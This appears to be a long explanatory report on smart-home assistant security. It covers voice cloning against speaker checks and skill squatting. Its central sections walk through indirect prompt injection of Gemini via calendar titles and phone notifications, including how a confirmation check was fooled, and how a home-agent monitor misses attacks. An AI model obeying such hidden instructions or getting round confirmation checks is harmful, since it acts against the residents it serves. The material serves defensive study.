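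Researchers used a long silence to keep their own Alexa skill running. The skill captured whatever the resident said next, fetched the real answer from Amazon's service and read it out in Alexa's voice. The skill could also have asked for a PIN.

In a trial in three homes, the skill captured all 41 commands that residents gave. Everyone noticed the slow replies but blamed a bug, and only one person restarted the device. The researchers also gave commands from outside all three homes, in two cases from 8 metres away through two walls. Everyone in the same room as the device heard the commands, but nobody heard them from beyond the adjacent rooms, so an attacker would do best when the residents are asleep or out. The participants already knew the researcher, as Esposito points out, and might have watched a stranger more closely.

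The team told Amazon in January 2021, and Amazon rated the faults as medium severity. Between December 2021 and January 2022, Amazon blocked the radio route and the long silence. Esposito wrote in 2023 that Amazon had still not properly fixed the Bluetooth route. His team also confirmed the self-issue and full-volume faults on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, but the tests don't show how later models behave.

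Commands in a smart speaker's own audio are, in principle, among the easier false inputs to block, because the software has an exact copy of what the speaker is playing. It can look for the wake word in that copy and ignore the matching sound at the microphones. A device with several microphones can also check whether a wake word arrives from one direction, like a person's voice, or from several.

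### Apps with names that sound alike

A user opens an Alexa skill by saying its name, without installing anything first. In 2018, Deepak Kumar and colleagues described skill squatting, in which someone publishes a skill whose name Alexa is likely to confuse with another skill's name. The two names may sound identical, differ only in where a compound word splits, or contain speech sounds that the recogniser mixes up. Esposito gives the example of a user who asks for "PayPal" and gets a skill called "PayPaul".

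A skill runs on its developer's server, so a developer could also pass Amazon's checks with a harmless version and change the code afterwards. Christopher Lentzsch and colleagues examined more than 90,000 skills in 2021 and found no systematic squatting. But they found that several skills could share one name, so a user could get the wrong skill even if Alexa heard the name correctly. Amazon's *Deprecated Features* states that skills can no longer take payments through Amazon Pay, which removes one way a squatter could have made money.

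With Alexa+, Amazon's newer language-model assistant, users no longer have to remember a brand or a set phrase, according to Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-ons*. If someone asks for Thai food, the assistant looks for a delivery service that fits. Amazon (2026) has also adopted the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting language models to outside tools, so that companies can bring existing services to Alexa+.

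A sound-alike name helps a dishonest developer much less when users don't have to say the name of the service they want. The developer would probably try to influence which service the assistant chooses instead, for instance through the service's description. The harm may also be greater, because Amazon tells developers that customers can order and pay within the conversation.

According to *Skills on Alexa+* by Aiir, a company that makes software for radio stations, Amazon will continue to support the original Alexa, but existing skills may stop working on a device that moves to Alexa+.

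### How an assistant compares voices

Voice recognition tries to supply the identity that a wake word lacks. When somebody registers their voice, a neural network turns a few phrases into a list of numbers e, called a voiceprint, which reflects features such as pitch, accent and the shape of the vocal tract. It later turns a new phrase into a second list, v. A common way to compare them is

score = (e · v) / (‖e‖ ‖v‖)

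The score approaches 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The assistant accepts the speaker if the score passes a threshold. Amazon, Apple and Google don't publish their exact methods, but Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* requires Alexa to identify the speaker with a confidence of at least 400 on Amazon's scale before unlocking a car.

Suppose the owner's scores average 0.7 and strangers' scores average 0.3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 rejects the owner 2.3% of the time and accepts a stranger equally often. Raising it to 0.6 cuts false acceptance to about 0.1% but rejects the owner about one time in six. Background noise or a sore throat would make that worse.

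A cloned voice upsets this trade-off because cloning software is designed to copy the features that the voiceprint measures. If a clone's scores average 0.65 with the same spread, the lower threshold accepts it 93% of the time and the higher one 69%. The stricter setting often rejects the owner, yet it stops fewer than a third of the clone's attempts. A low false-acceptance rate measured with human strangers is a poor guide to how often a system will accept clones.

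The wake phrase makes the comparison harder still. "Alexa" lasts less than a second, which gives the network little speech to judge.

### What three assistants did for strangers and clones

Researchers at Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh tested these checks on a HomePod mini, an Echo Show 5 and a Google Home Mini. They spoke or played commands from within a metre in a quiet living room. Palacios-Castrillo, Palacios and colleagues published the results in June 2026 in *Analysis of the security and privacy of smart personal assistants*.

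Before anyone had registered a voice, the Echo made a purchase on Amazon without any verification and gave out the owner's home address. The Google speaker revealed private information about the owner and their contacts. The HomePod refused all the sensitive requests.

After the owner registered a voice, all three assistants refused sensitive requests from strangers, but they checked the speaker's voice only on the wake phrase. If the owner said "Hey Siri" and someone else finished the sentence, the assistant treated the whole request as the owner's. An attacker therefore has to imitate the owner's voice for only one or two words.

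Recordings of the owner got past all three devices. The HomePod ignored them at normal speed but accepted them when the researchers played them at 1.2 or 1.5 times the original speed. A generic synthetic voice never passed as the owner.

The team then cloned the owner's voice with four tools, using recordings that didn't contain the wake phrases:

| Cloning tool | Apple HomePod mini | Amazon Echo Show 5 | Google Home Mini |
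|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble.AI | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| PlayHT | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Coqui XTTS v2 | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| SV2TTS | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |

The researchers gave SV2TTS 13 seconds of the owner's speech and Coqui 14, although the tools' developers say that five and three seconds, respectively, are enough. The paper is inconsistent about Resemble.AI, the tool that fooled everything. The researchers write in their description of the method that the victim had to read set phrases, but in the conclusion they write that any recording would do. The difference matters because few victims would read out a script for an attacker, but many have a video online.

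The researchers tested the HomePod on software version 16.6, from 2023, and turned off the owner's other Apple devices so that the voice check worked alone. Normally the HomePod needs the owner's iPhone nearby to send a message, and it offers to check an unfamiliar speaker through Face ID or a passcode on the phone. Even with Resemble.AI's clone, the HomePod answered "who am I?" with "you sound like" the owner, which suggests lower confidence.

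Each result in the table comes from at least ten attempts, and Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues describe the assistants as almost perfectly consistent. But in a longer test with two cloned voices, three attempts came out differently from the rest. If an assistant rejects a clone 97% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try 50 times has a 78% chance of getting in. Limiting the number of attempts removes much of that advantage.

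### What the checks cost the people who use them

Voice liveness detection tests whether a voice comes from a live person or a loudspeaker. Some methods look for low frequencies that a loudspeaker produces and a human voice does not. Others use an extra sensor to detect the breath that accompanies speech. If it works, liveness detection stops recordings, cloned voices, advertisements and commands the device issues to itself, but not someone speaking through the letterbox.

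People also struggle to tell human voices from synthetic ones. In an online game run by Palacios-Castrillo's team, players were right in 57.1% of 890 answers, little better than guessing. They identified Resemble.AI's voices as artificial only 27% of the time, so a resident in the next room might not notice that a voice was cloned.

Blocking every synthetic voice would shut out some of the people who gain most from voice control. People with severe speech impairments may use a device that speaks for them, and Esposito cites research on people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, who send messages this way through Siri and an Echo. He proposes letting each household choose from four levels:

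- accept all synthetic voices;
- accept them but block self-issued commands;
- accept only synthetic voices that the household has registered;
- block them all.

Registering one synthetic voice seems the best choice for someone who relies on a speech device, but an attacker can use the same voice if it comes from a public service. To make the second level possible, Esposito built a neural network that blocks self-issued commands without rejecting other synthetic speech.

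Voice matching is also awkward for guests, who can play music but not use anything private, and for children, whose voices change as they grow. In homes that leave voice purchasing open to everyone, any guest or child can place an order. Tom's Guide's *My kids bought extreme fart extension for Alexa* recommends turning voice purchasing off or adding a code.

A spoken PIN doesn't depend on anyone's voice, so it works for guests and for people who use speech devices. A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities, and asmag reported that Schlage's locks disabled voice unlocking after more than three wrong attempts. Three guesses have a 0.03% chance of success. But the owner has to say the number aloud, so a guest can overhear it, a phone can record it, and a malicious skill like the one in the Echo experiments can prompt the owner for it. Somebody who lives in the home probably knows it already.

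Requiring the owner to confirm a command on their phone is a stronger check, because an attacker needs both the phone and the face, fingerprint or passcode that unlocks it. It also makes voice control much less convenient, particularly for people who use it because they cannot handle a phone.

Turning off the microphone stops every attack through sound, but it also stops every legitimate voice request. About 89% of the 18 Echo owners in the 2022 survey rarely or never turned it off. So small a sample gives only a rough idea, but the result is unsurprising for a product designed to listen for requests.

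### What it takes to open a door or buy something

| Assistant | Unlocking a door by voice | Buying by voice |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Off until the owner enables it in the app, then a spoken PIN | Allowed unless the owner restricts it |
| Google | Gemini doesn't support it; the older Google Assistant asks for a PIN | The Home Mini in the 2026 study could search for products but not buy them |
| Apple | Usually needs confirmation on the owner's iPhone | The HomePod mini in the 2026 study could search for products but not buy them |

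Alexa's voice unlocking is off by default, according to a developer page that Amazon updated in September 2026. When the feature arrived, Consumer Reports wrote that owners had to re-enter their account password to turn it on and say a PIN each time they used it. Instructions from the lock maker Solity (2026) still require a four-digit PIN.

Alexa's rules for shopping are looser. The owner can turn voice purchasing off, require a four-digit code or, as Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* explains, accept orders only from recognised voices. That last setting does not cover digital purchases such as Kindle books and Amazon Pay transactions, and the 2026 results suggest that a cloned voice could get past it. A false order usually does limited harm because the goods go to the owner's address and the owner can cancel or return them.

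Google has become stricter about unlocking doors by voice. By August 2025, moralesvicente, a community specialist on Google's support forum, was telling users that Gemini doesn't unlock doors or garages. Lock makers disagree on the details. eufy's *How do I connect my Matter devices to Google Home?* says that Google's speakers can lock its doors by voice but not unlock them, while Nuki says that the move to Gemini ended both for its locks. Neither page is dated, so Google may have changed the rules since. Under the older Google Assistant, some products, such as Homey's home controller, let the owner choose which devices need a PIN, according to Homey's *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant*.

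Some device makers block certain voice commands themselves instead of leaving the decision to the assistant. According to SimpliSafe's *Can I use Amazon Alexa or Google Assistant to communicate*, the company's lock can't be unlocked by voice, although arming the alarm by voice also locks the door.

These rules depend on the assistant identifying a device as a lock or a door. *Nabu Casa Alexa secure entities*, a forum thread about the home automation software Home Assistant, describes doors that Alexa opened without a PIN when the user asked it to turn them on rather than open them. Users can also create such gaps themselves. In *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, a thread on the forum of the device maker Wyze, Joe complained that he could no longer unlock his door from the car with a PIN. A suggested workaround was to add a smart plug with nothing connected to it and an automation rule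 that unlocks the door whenever the plug turns on. Anyone who can ask the assistant to switch on the plug could then unlock the door without a PIN or voice check.

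## How hidden text makes language-model assistants operate a home

Spoken PINs and voice checks test the person talking to an assistant. A language-model assistant also reads calendar invitations, emails and messages, many of them written by other people. If one of these contains an instruction, the assistant may carry it out with the owner's permissions, even though the owner made an innocent request and passed every check.

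### Why a model confuses information with orders

A language model receives one long sequence of text. The maker's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever a tool has fetched all go into it, and the model writes its reply piece by piece from

P(next piece | standing instructions, request, fetched text, reply so far)

Developers mark where each part of the model's input begins and train the model to follow the user's instructions rather than any in the fetched text. The training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the fetched text but doesn't rule it out. The fetched text has to influence the reply, because a summary of an email depends on the email, and nothing in the model's calculation separates using the text as information from following it as instructions.

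Simon Willison coined the term prompt injection in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for a name or address. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) trace both attacks to a failure to separate commands from data, but they consider the analogy misleading because it suggests that a good enough filter would solve the problem. They also think it understates the harm, which can extend to everything the assistant has permission to do.

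The user is the attacker in direct prompt injection but the victim in indirect injection, which matters more in a home. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect injection as outside content influencing an assistant that its source has no authority to direct. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker doesn't need access to the conversation, only a way to put text where the assistant will look. The survey cites benchmarks in which such attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against leading models.

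A model can only write text, so it needs a tool to operate a lamp. It writes a short request that names the tool and the lamp, and an ordinary program turns the request into a command. The program can check that the request is well formed and that the account may control the lamp. A request prompted by a stranger's email passes both checks, and the lamp's own check of the sender, just as one prompted by the owner would.

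### An invitation, a question and a thank-you

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used hidden text to operate home devices through Google's Gemini assistants. They attacked only their own accounts. An attacker would need a laptop and the victim's email address.

1. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. Under the most permissive calendar setting, the event appears without the victim accepting it. Owners can limit this to known senders, but a former partner or a colleague may already count as known.
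2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini's main model passes the request to a calendar component, which fetches the titles and returns them.
3. The hostile title is now part of the text from which the main model works. It imitates a new order from the user, to be carried out when the user next says something ordinary, such as "thanks".
4. The victim thanks Gemini. The main model calls the home-control tool, and a window opens, the boiler starts or the lights come on.

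Google had already tried to keep the components apart. Only the main model could start another component, and each component's working text stayed private, so the calendar component couldn't control the window. But it had to return the titles to the main model for the victim to get an answer. The attack waited for the next message, then got the main model to start the home component, which the main model was allowed to do. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had published this trick earlier as "delayed tool invocation".

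Nassi and colleagues analysed 14 scenarios, of which three involved home devices:

| What the attack exploited | Outcome | Researchers' risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Abusive speech | High |
| | Spam | Medium |
| | Phishing | Very high |
| The assistant's long-term memory | Disinformation | Low |
| The calendar's own tools | Events deleted or added | Medium |
| Home controls | Windows opened | Critical |
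| | Boiler turned on | High |
| | Lights switched | High |
| Other apps on the phone | File downloaded | Medium |
| | User's location found | High |
| | Live video sent through Zoom | Critical |
| | Meeting details stolen | Very high |
| | Emails stolen | Critical |
| | Self-spreading worm | Critical |

The paper describes new demonstrations for 11 of these. Rehberger had already shown the disinformation attack, and the researchers inferred the phishing and worm scenarios from their other results.

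### Rating the danger

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but in their list 10 out of 14 do, or 71%. They may have counted the Zoom attack twice, since they ran it through both an invitation and an email. That would make 11 out of 15, or 73%.

The researchers did the scoring themselves, with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rated six factors from 0 to 3, with higher numbers for easier attacks, and averaged them. The calendar attack needs standard equipment (3), moderate skill (2), no special moment (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a common user action (2):

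(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The score measures how easily someone could mount the attack, not how often it worked or how many people would try it.

The impact scale also gives high ratings to minor events. Switching on a light counts as a moderate safety impact, and because the likelihood is "very likely", the risk is rated high, the same as for finding out where the victim is. The critical rating for opening the window is easier to defend. It is based on the loss of privacy, because somebody could photograph the resident through the opening. The chance of a burglary alone would have made the risk only very high. Many homes have lights that a voice assistant can switch on, but few have windows that it can open.

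On 22 February 2025, the researchers told Google about the attacks. In a reply printed in the paper, Google called the scenarios "theoretical" but listed the fixes it had deployed: user confirmation for sensitive actions (including device control), stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. "Theoretical" is hard to accept, because the attacks had operated appliances through a publicly released product.

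Nassi and colleagues also estimated the risk that would remain if assistants adopted their recommended protections. They assumed that an attacker would then need expert skill, a cluster of processors, detailed knowledge of the protections and several months. The average likelihood score fell to 7/6, about 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack is no longer rated "unlikely". One more point on any factor would raise the attack that opens a window from medium risk back to high.

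### A yes to the wrong question

Google's fixes differed from the recommended set, and a new attack soon got past them with much less effort than the estimate assumed. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), from SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, describes an attack through notifications from SMS, WhatsApp, Slack or any other app that puts a message on the victim's phone. The hidden instructions took effect after the victim asked Gemini's voice assistant to read out the notifications.

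Hidden text that told Gemini to open a window after the user's next "yes" or "thanks" no longer worked, and Gemini refused every time. But it opened the window if it had first asked whether to do so and the user had said yes. SafeBreach's researcher inferred that the safety check compared the assistant's last output with the user's last reply, and allowed the action if the two fitted together.

The new attack made the assistant ask a harmless question that the user heard, along with a question about opening the window, which was asked in a form that the user either didn't hear or didn't understand. The user said "yes" to the harmless question, but the check counted it as approval to open the window.

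Voice assistants make this easier because they turn on the microphone after asking a question, which invites an answer. People who have their notifications read aloud are often driving or busy, and may never look at the screen. SafeBreach used the method to control home appliances and start a Zoom video stream. It also saved false information in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled a daily task, neither of which it had managed with the earlier technique. That memory belongs to the user's Google account, so SafeBreach warns that poisoning it through a phone could also affect a smart speaker.

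SafeBreach reported the problem on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved content classifier had mitigated it. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* gives the same account of the fix. *Noćna mora na Androidu*, from the Bosnian news site Mondo, reports that there is no evidence criminals used the flaw. The home-control attack worked only if the user had the notifications read out and then answered a question, so Mondo overstated the danger when it wrote that Gemini only had to notice the message.

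A fixed program, instead of the model, could ask the user to confirm a command. It would read the pending command, speak a sentence such as "Open the bedroom window?" and accept an answer only to that sentence. Text in a message could still cause an unwanted question, but it couldn't disguise what the user was being asked to approve. This would address the mismatch between what the user heard and what the check examined more directly than a classifier that recognises hostile text, which doesn't correct the mismatch.

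### Speech and screens in the room

AudioHijack hides its influence in the sound of a recording, but ordinary words in a room can also mislead an assistant that watches and listens. If a television character tells somebody to turn off the lights, or a resident tells a child to, the assistant can mistake the words for an order to itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PromptShield Home*, call this ambient multimodal prompt injection, and it doesn't require an attacker.

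They tested it with 17 short video clips that two researchers acted out in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. Each clip came with a possible action, such as turning off a light or sending an emergency alert, and the system had to carry it out, block it or ask the user. In 14 clips, the system should not have carried out the action. The other three showed two genuine commands and a real fall. Some clips formed pairs, such as the real fall and a yoga pose that looked like a fall.

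| System | Acted when it should not have (of 14) | Acted when it should have (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors for wake words, body poses and on-screen text | 14 | 3 |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 |
| Vision model with a description of the scene | 1 | 0 |
| Vision model with a transcript of the speech | 4 | 0 |
| Audio-visual model, three versions of the prompt | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Majority vote over three answers | 1 | 0 |
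| Several models with specialist roles | 0 | 0 |
| One model judging the answers of two others | 1 | 1 |

The simple detectors acted every time. Eight of the nine model set-ups carried out none of the three necessary actions, and all nine missed the fall.

The detector result is weaker than it looks because Zhang and colleagues wrote down what a typical detector would do in each clip instead of running one. Every clip contained something that would set a detector off, but a real one would sometimes miss a fall too.

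Seventeen clips is also a very small sample. Even if the clips were a random sample, a system that carried out none of the three necessary actions could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, and one that made no mistakes in the 14 other clips could still act wrongly up to 19% of the time. The clips weren't random, because the researchers scripted them around known problems, and only three showed a television or screen playing what sounded like a command. The models were openly available and had 30 billion and 7 billion parameters, so the results don't show how Gemini or Alexa+ would behave.

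The set-ups also failed in different ways. The vision model blocked the genuine requests, while the audio-visual model asked the user in at least 14 of the 17 clips. Asking is reasonable when somebody may have wanted the light off, but it won't help a person who has fallen and can't answer. The audio-visual model wasn't reliably cautious either, as its decision changed on 16 of the 17 clips over five repeated runs.

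Overall accuracy hides these failures. A program that never did anything would get 14 of the 17 clips right, or 82%, which equals the best score of any model set-up. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using a sensitive physical sensor to detect falls and a model to filter out false alarms. But every model missed the fall in their test, so a model that could cancel alarms would have cancelled that one. It would be safer to let the model ask the resident whether they are all right, and to send the alert if nobody answers.

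In the result most relevant to prompt injection, the vision model's wrong actions rose to four in 14 when it received a transcript of the speech, and it still carried out none of the necessary ones. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the transcripts, and conclude that the main difficulty is working out who said something and to whom. Adding cameras and microphones won't solve this problem by itself.

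### Filtering the text and asking first

A maker can scan incoming text before the model acts on it. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that check web pages, emails and files for hidden instructions before the planning model receives them, and then further checks within the model. Google acknowledges that no detector catches every attempt, so an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version gets through, unless the service blocks the sender first.

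Asking the user to confirm an action limits the damage when a filter fails. In Google's current design, a separate component compares the exact details of the next action with the user's original request and the steps taken so far. If the action has a serious effect in the real world, the component asks the user to confirm it, even if the user has given a tool standing permission. This comparison would be a strong defence against the calendar attack, because a question about upcoming events gives no reason to open a window. However, Google describes the comparison for websites and connected apps and doesn't mention home devices.

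People would soon say yes without thinking if an assistant asked them to confirm every small action. Nassi and colleagues also propose a countdown with a cancel button, but leave it out of their risk calculation because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. A user who is asleep or out of the room can't do that. A button that reverses the action afterwards is useful for a boiler, but less useful for a window if a burglar has already climbed in.

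### Keeping outside text away from the controls

An assistant can't open a lock if it has no tool for doing so. Amazon says that a visitor's conversation with Alexa+ through a Ring doorbell is separate from the smart home controls. If the separation is complete, Amazon doesn't have to detect malicious visitors, because they can at most make the assistant say something odd. But the doorbell also can't let in a friend or a plumber.

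An assistant that reads the calendar and also runs the heating can't use such a complete separation. Nassi and colleagues suggest requiring the user's approval before the assistant starts another component once it has read outside text. They also suggest generating the reply twice, with and without the outside text, and comparing the two. If somebody asks about next week's events, neither reply should include a command to open a window, so a window command that appears only when the outside text is included would reveal the attack. But a request to warm the house before the first meeting would also produce different commands, because the right time depends on the calendar. The method also roughly doubles the computing.

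AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, advises companies to start with fixed controls outside the model instead of relying on the model's reasoning or on instructions in its prompt. The simplest such control is to limit the model's tools, for example by not letting Gemini unlock doors. Google says Gemini on phones can still operate lights, sockets, heaters, thermostats, curtains and shutters, but that users shouldn't rely on it where a failure could cause injury. A successful injection could therefore still increase the heating bill, but it shouldn't be able to unlock the front door.

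Such limits apply only to commands that the software recognises as sensitive. With the smart-plug workaround suggested to Joe, a harmless-looking command would unlock the door, whether it came from hidden text or a voice. In a forum thread, *"Alexa, Open Overhead Garage Door" w/o PIN*, a Home Assistant user reports that Alexa required a PIN for a garage door that Gemini opened without one. This is one person's account, and the difference could be due to how the user had set up the door.

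### Watching the assistant's actions

Monitoring can look for harmful actions regardless of what text caused them. In *AegisMCP*, Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for homes where the assistant uses tools through the Model Context Protocol. It runs on a small home computer and records each tool call, each newly installed source of tools and each outgoing connection, but not the contents of messages.

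Every ten seconds, the monitor arranges these records into a graph that links assistants, tools, devices and internet addresses. It scores how unusual the links are, how long the chain of actions is and whether an address is new. An assistant that reads a settings file, summarises it and sends the result to an unfamiliar address would score highly, although each step is normal by itself.

With the alarm threshold set to flag 2% of harmless sessions, the monitor caught 55.7% of attack sessions. A detector that used only network traffic caught 12.7%, and one that followed the order of tool calls caught 22.8%. Zhan and colleagues reported 0.072 false alarms an hour, or about 12 a week, so a household would probably stop reading the alerts long before a real attack.

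The figures are also weak evidence of how well the monitor detects attacks on doors and windows. They come from attacks that stole data or installed a malicious set of tools, and the team separately tested physical actions such as unlocking a door at night. An attack that opens a window needs only one command, so it leaves a much shorter record of activity. The test home had 19 simulated devices and one real camera, and a tenth of its sessions were attacks. The monitor only raises alerts, and because it works in ten-second batches, a window could already be open when the alert arrived.

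### Gemini for Home and Alexa+

Gemini for Home, the version for speakers and displays, combines the abilities that the calendar attack used. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists calendar events and home controls among the assistant's basic functions. An optional setting called Continued Conversation keeps it listening for a few seconds after each answer, so a resident can reply "thanks" without repeating the wake word. The page mentions a way to restrict searches of camera history to recognised voices, but no confirmation step for device commands. Google told Nassi and colleagues in 2025 that confirmations covered device control, so the speakers may have them too. The researchers tested the phone app, the web app and Google Assistant before these speakers received Gemini.

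According to *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (McNeal, 2026), a June 2026 update makes Gemini for Home start by accident less often, filter background speech better and end the conversation when the user says "no thanks". These changes should reduce the mistakes that a television causes, but they don't address instructions in a calendar entry, which reach the model as text.

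Google also lets owners describe an event in ordinary language and have a routine start when a camera picks it up, as Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reports. Nobody makes a request when the routine runs, so a check that compares an action with the user's latest request has no relevant request to use. The owner may have given the instruction weeks earlier, and the model alone decides whether the event has happened.

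Alexa+ can also act on the contents of emails, documents and messages that users share with it, according to CyberGuy's *Amazon unveils Alexa Plus, the AI assistant that finally gets you*. This gives an attacker less access than an assistant that searches the inbox by itself, but people often share messages that they haven't read closely. Amazon is giving Alexa+ finer control over appliances through a new toolkit. In one of Amazon's examples, the assistant chooses among 30 washing cycles based on a description of a stained football shirt. The first brands to use the toolkit include Whirlpool and the lock maker Yale Home.

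Amazon's *Understand Smart Home Security Add-ons* shows that these add-ons can let Alexa lock and unlock doors, show camera pictures and arm an alarm. The PIN that Alexa requires for unlocking protects better against hidden text than against a guest, because a stranger who hides instructions in an email has never heard the PIN, as a guest might have. This protection works only if a program outside the model checks the PIN, because hidden text could make a model that does the checking itself skip that step.

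Amazon attacked its own Alexa+ assistant to find weaknesses, according to Vumetric's *How Amazon red-teamed Alexa+ to keep your kids from ordering 50 pizzas* (2025). This short notice of an article in The Register gives no results. Nassi et al. and SafeBreach tested only Google's assistants, so their successful attacks on Gemini don't show that Alexa+ is safer.

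## How one false report spreads through a connected home

If a household has set up an automation rule, one false report from a cheap sensor may be enough to open a window in an empty house, even if no one speaks to an assistant or sends it a message.

### Rules, hubs and cloud links

An automation rule has a trigger, an action and sometimes a condition, as in "when the storm door opens, if somebody is home, unlock the inner door". The program that runs the rule waits for a message that the trigger has occurred, looks up the latest value it has stored for the condition, and sends the command if that value meets the condition.

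In some homes, a local hub, such as Apple's HomePod speaker, receives the messages and runs the rules. In others, each device reports to its maker's server, which passes the event to a platform such as Samsung SmartThings or Alexa. The platform runs the rule and sends a command to the lock maker's server, so one closing door can involve three companies' computers. *SAFECHAIN* (2019) reports that users of IFTTT, a service for linking devices and websites, had created more than 19 million rules by 2015. Together the rules ran 600 million times a month, or roughly once a day each.

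A thermometer has no permission to open a window, but its reading can trigger a rule that makes the hub open one, because the owner gave the hub control of everything in the house. An owner may choose a lock with great care and buy the cheapest thermometer in the shop, although keeping burglars out now depends on both.

### From a warm thermometer to an open window

Suppose a household has a rule that opens the bedroom window when the room gets hotter than 28 °C. Everyone is out and the front door is locked.

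1. A reading of 29 °C reaches the hub.
2. The hub finds the matching rule and sends an "open" command to the window's motor.
3. The motor checks that the command came from the hub, which it did, and opens the window.
4. A burglar climbs in. The door stays locked throughout, and its log is accurate.

An attacker can cause the first step by misleading the thermometer or sending a message in its name. They can also turn on a heater, as in an example from *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* (Ding and Hu, 2018). The reading is then true, so a system like Peeves, which compares each report with other sensors, would confirm it. Heaters also tend to have weaker protection than doors. Google, for instance, lets Gemini operate heaters but not unlock doors, so in this home a hidden instruction to turn on the heater could open a window.

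The heater needs time and enough power to warm the room. A 40-cubic-metre room contains about 48 kg of air, which takes about 48 kilojoules to warm by one degree. A 2-kilowatt heater could therefore raise the air from 20 to 28 °C in a little over three minutes if the walls and furniture absorbed no heat. They absorb a lot, so a real room would take much longer, and a small heater might never warm it to 28 °C.

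### How often rules form chains

Ding and Hu built a program called IoTMon to look for such chains among the 185 official SmartThings apps, which users installed at the time to automate their homes. These apps mostly worked like rules. IoTMon extracted the triggers and actions from each app's code, then used the app's description to decide which of seven physical channels, such as temperature, smoke or light, the app could sense or change. It recorded a chain whenever one app's action could affect a channel that set off another app.

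IoTMon could analyse 135 of the apps, which formed 162 different chains. It ranked the chains by how much each one's combination of channels differed from those in ordinary single apps, on the assumption that unusual combinations are risky. It flagged 48 chains, and Ding and Hu judged by hand that 37 of them were risky. In the highest-scoring chain, a heater could give off smoke and set off an alarm, which would open windows and unlock doors.

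These figures are for chains that the available apps could form, not chains found in people's homes. A household with three apps may have no chain at all. IoTMon also ignored the strength of physical effects, so a kettle and a radiator could both count as sources of heat. Later measurements suggest that many of the links don't work in practice. *IoTSafe*, which tested devices while they ran, confirmed 39 of 130 potential physical interactions, or 30%. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (2021) describes a rival system that measured the effects of devices in a real home and found 16 violations of safety rules. According to the paper, IoTMon would have found two of the 16 and raised 18 false alarms. In that home, for example, switching on the oven didn't warm the room enough to trigger anything by itself.

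Ding and Hu suggest adding a condition to the window rule, so that the window opens only if a sensor detects somebody at home. An attacker trying to open it with a heater would then also have to make the house seem occupied.

### False presence and phantom devices

Many connected homes use a phone's location to decide whether its owner is home. A phone left at home therefore makes the system treat the house as occupied all day. Someone who can unlock the phone, such as an abusive partner, can also supply a false position. Android has a developer setting that lets an app do this for testing. The phone encrypts and sends the false position as it would a true one.

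An attacker may be able to replace a device. *Discovering and Understanding the Security Hazards in the Interactions between IoT Devices* (2018) describes how researchers remotely replaced a real device in the maker's cloud with a phantom one that existed only as software. The owner's commands then went to the phantom, and the attacker chose what data the owner saw.

A false report can also keep affecting a system after it ends if the system learns from its readings, as a thermostat does when it learns a household's routine. Lupu shows how a single added data point can move the boundary that a learning program draws between two groups, and reports that his team needed few false points to cause substantial errors. The experiments didn't involve home devices.

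### Alarms that arrive late

An attacker can also mislead a hub by delaying true messages. Fu, Zeng and colleagues tested this on 50 popular home devices in their 2022 study, *IoT Phantom-Delay Attacks*, and it worked on all of them. The attacker needs control of one Wi-Fi device on the home network, such as a hacked gadget, and redirects another device's traffic through it.

Most Wi-Fi devices protect their messages with TLS, the encryption that secures websites. TLS detects forged, altered or reordered messages within a connection, but it doesn't check how long a message took to arrive. TCP, a lower layer, confirms delivery with unencrypted receipts. The attacker's device can therefore return a receipt immediately while holding back the message, and the connection appears normal to both ends.

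The remaining limit comes from the device's own timeouts. Many devices send a short "still here" message every P seconds and close the connection if no answer comes within T seconds. The attacker can't let this message overtake the one they are holding, because TLS would reveal the change of order. If an event happens t seconds after the last "still here" message, the longest safe delay is

(P − t) + T

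For a Philips Hue motion sensor, P was 120 seconds and T was 60, so the attacker could hold back a report for 60 to 180 seconds, or 120 on average.

Fu and colleagues tested 48 devices with cloud servers. The longest possible delay was at least 30 seconds for all of them except a SimpliSafe keypad, where it was 20 seconds. Apple's HomeKit devices sent no "still here" messages and the hub didn't acknowledge events, so in theory a delay had no upper limit. The longest in the tests was about 24 minutes.

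A one-minute delay matters if the message reports smoke or a burst pipe. A delay can also make a rule do the wrong thing, because a rule often depends on two devices and TLS keeps messages in order only within one connection. Fu and colleagues collected 11 rules from smart home forums and reproduced them. In one test, a resident left home and the attacker held back the "away" message for 40 seconds. During that time, someone pulled the storm door open, and the hub unlocked the inner door because its latest record was still "home".

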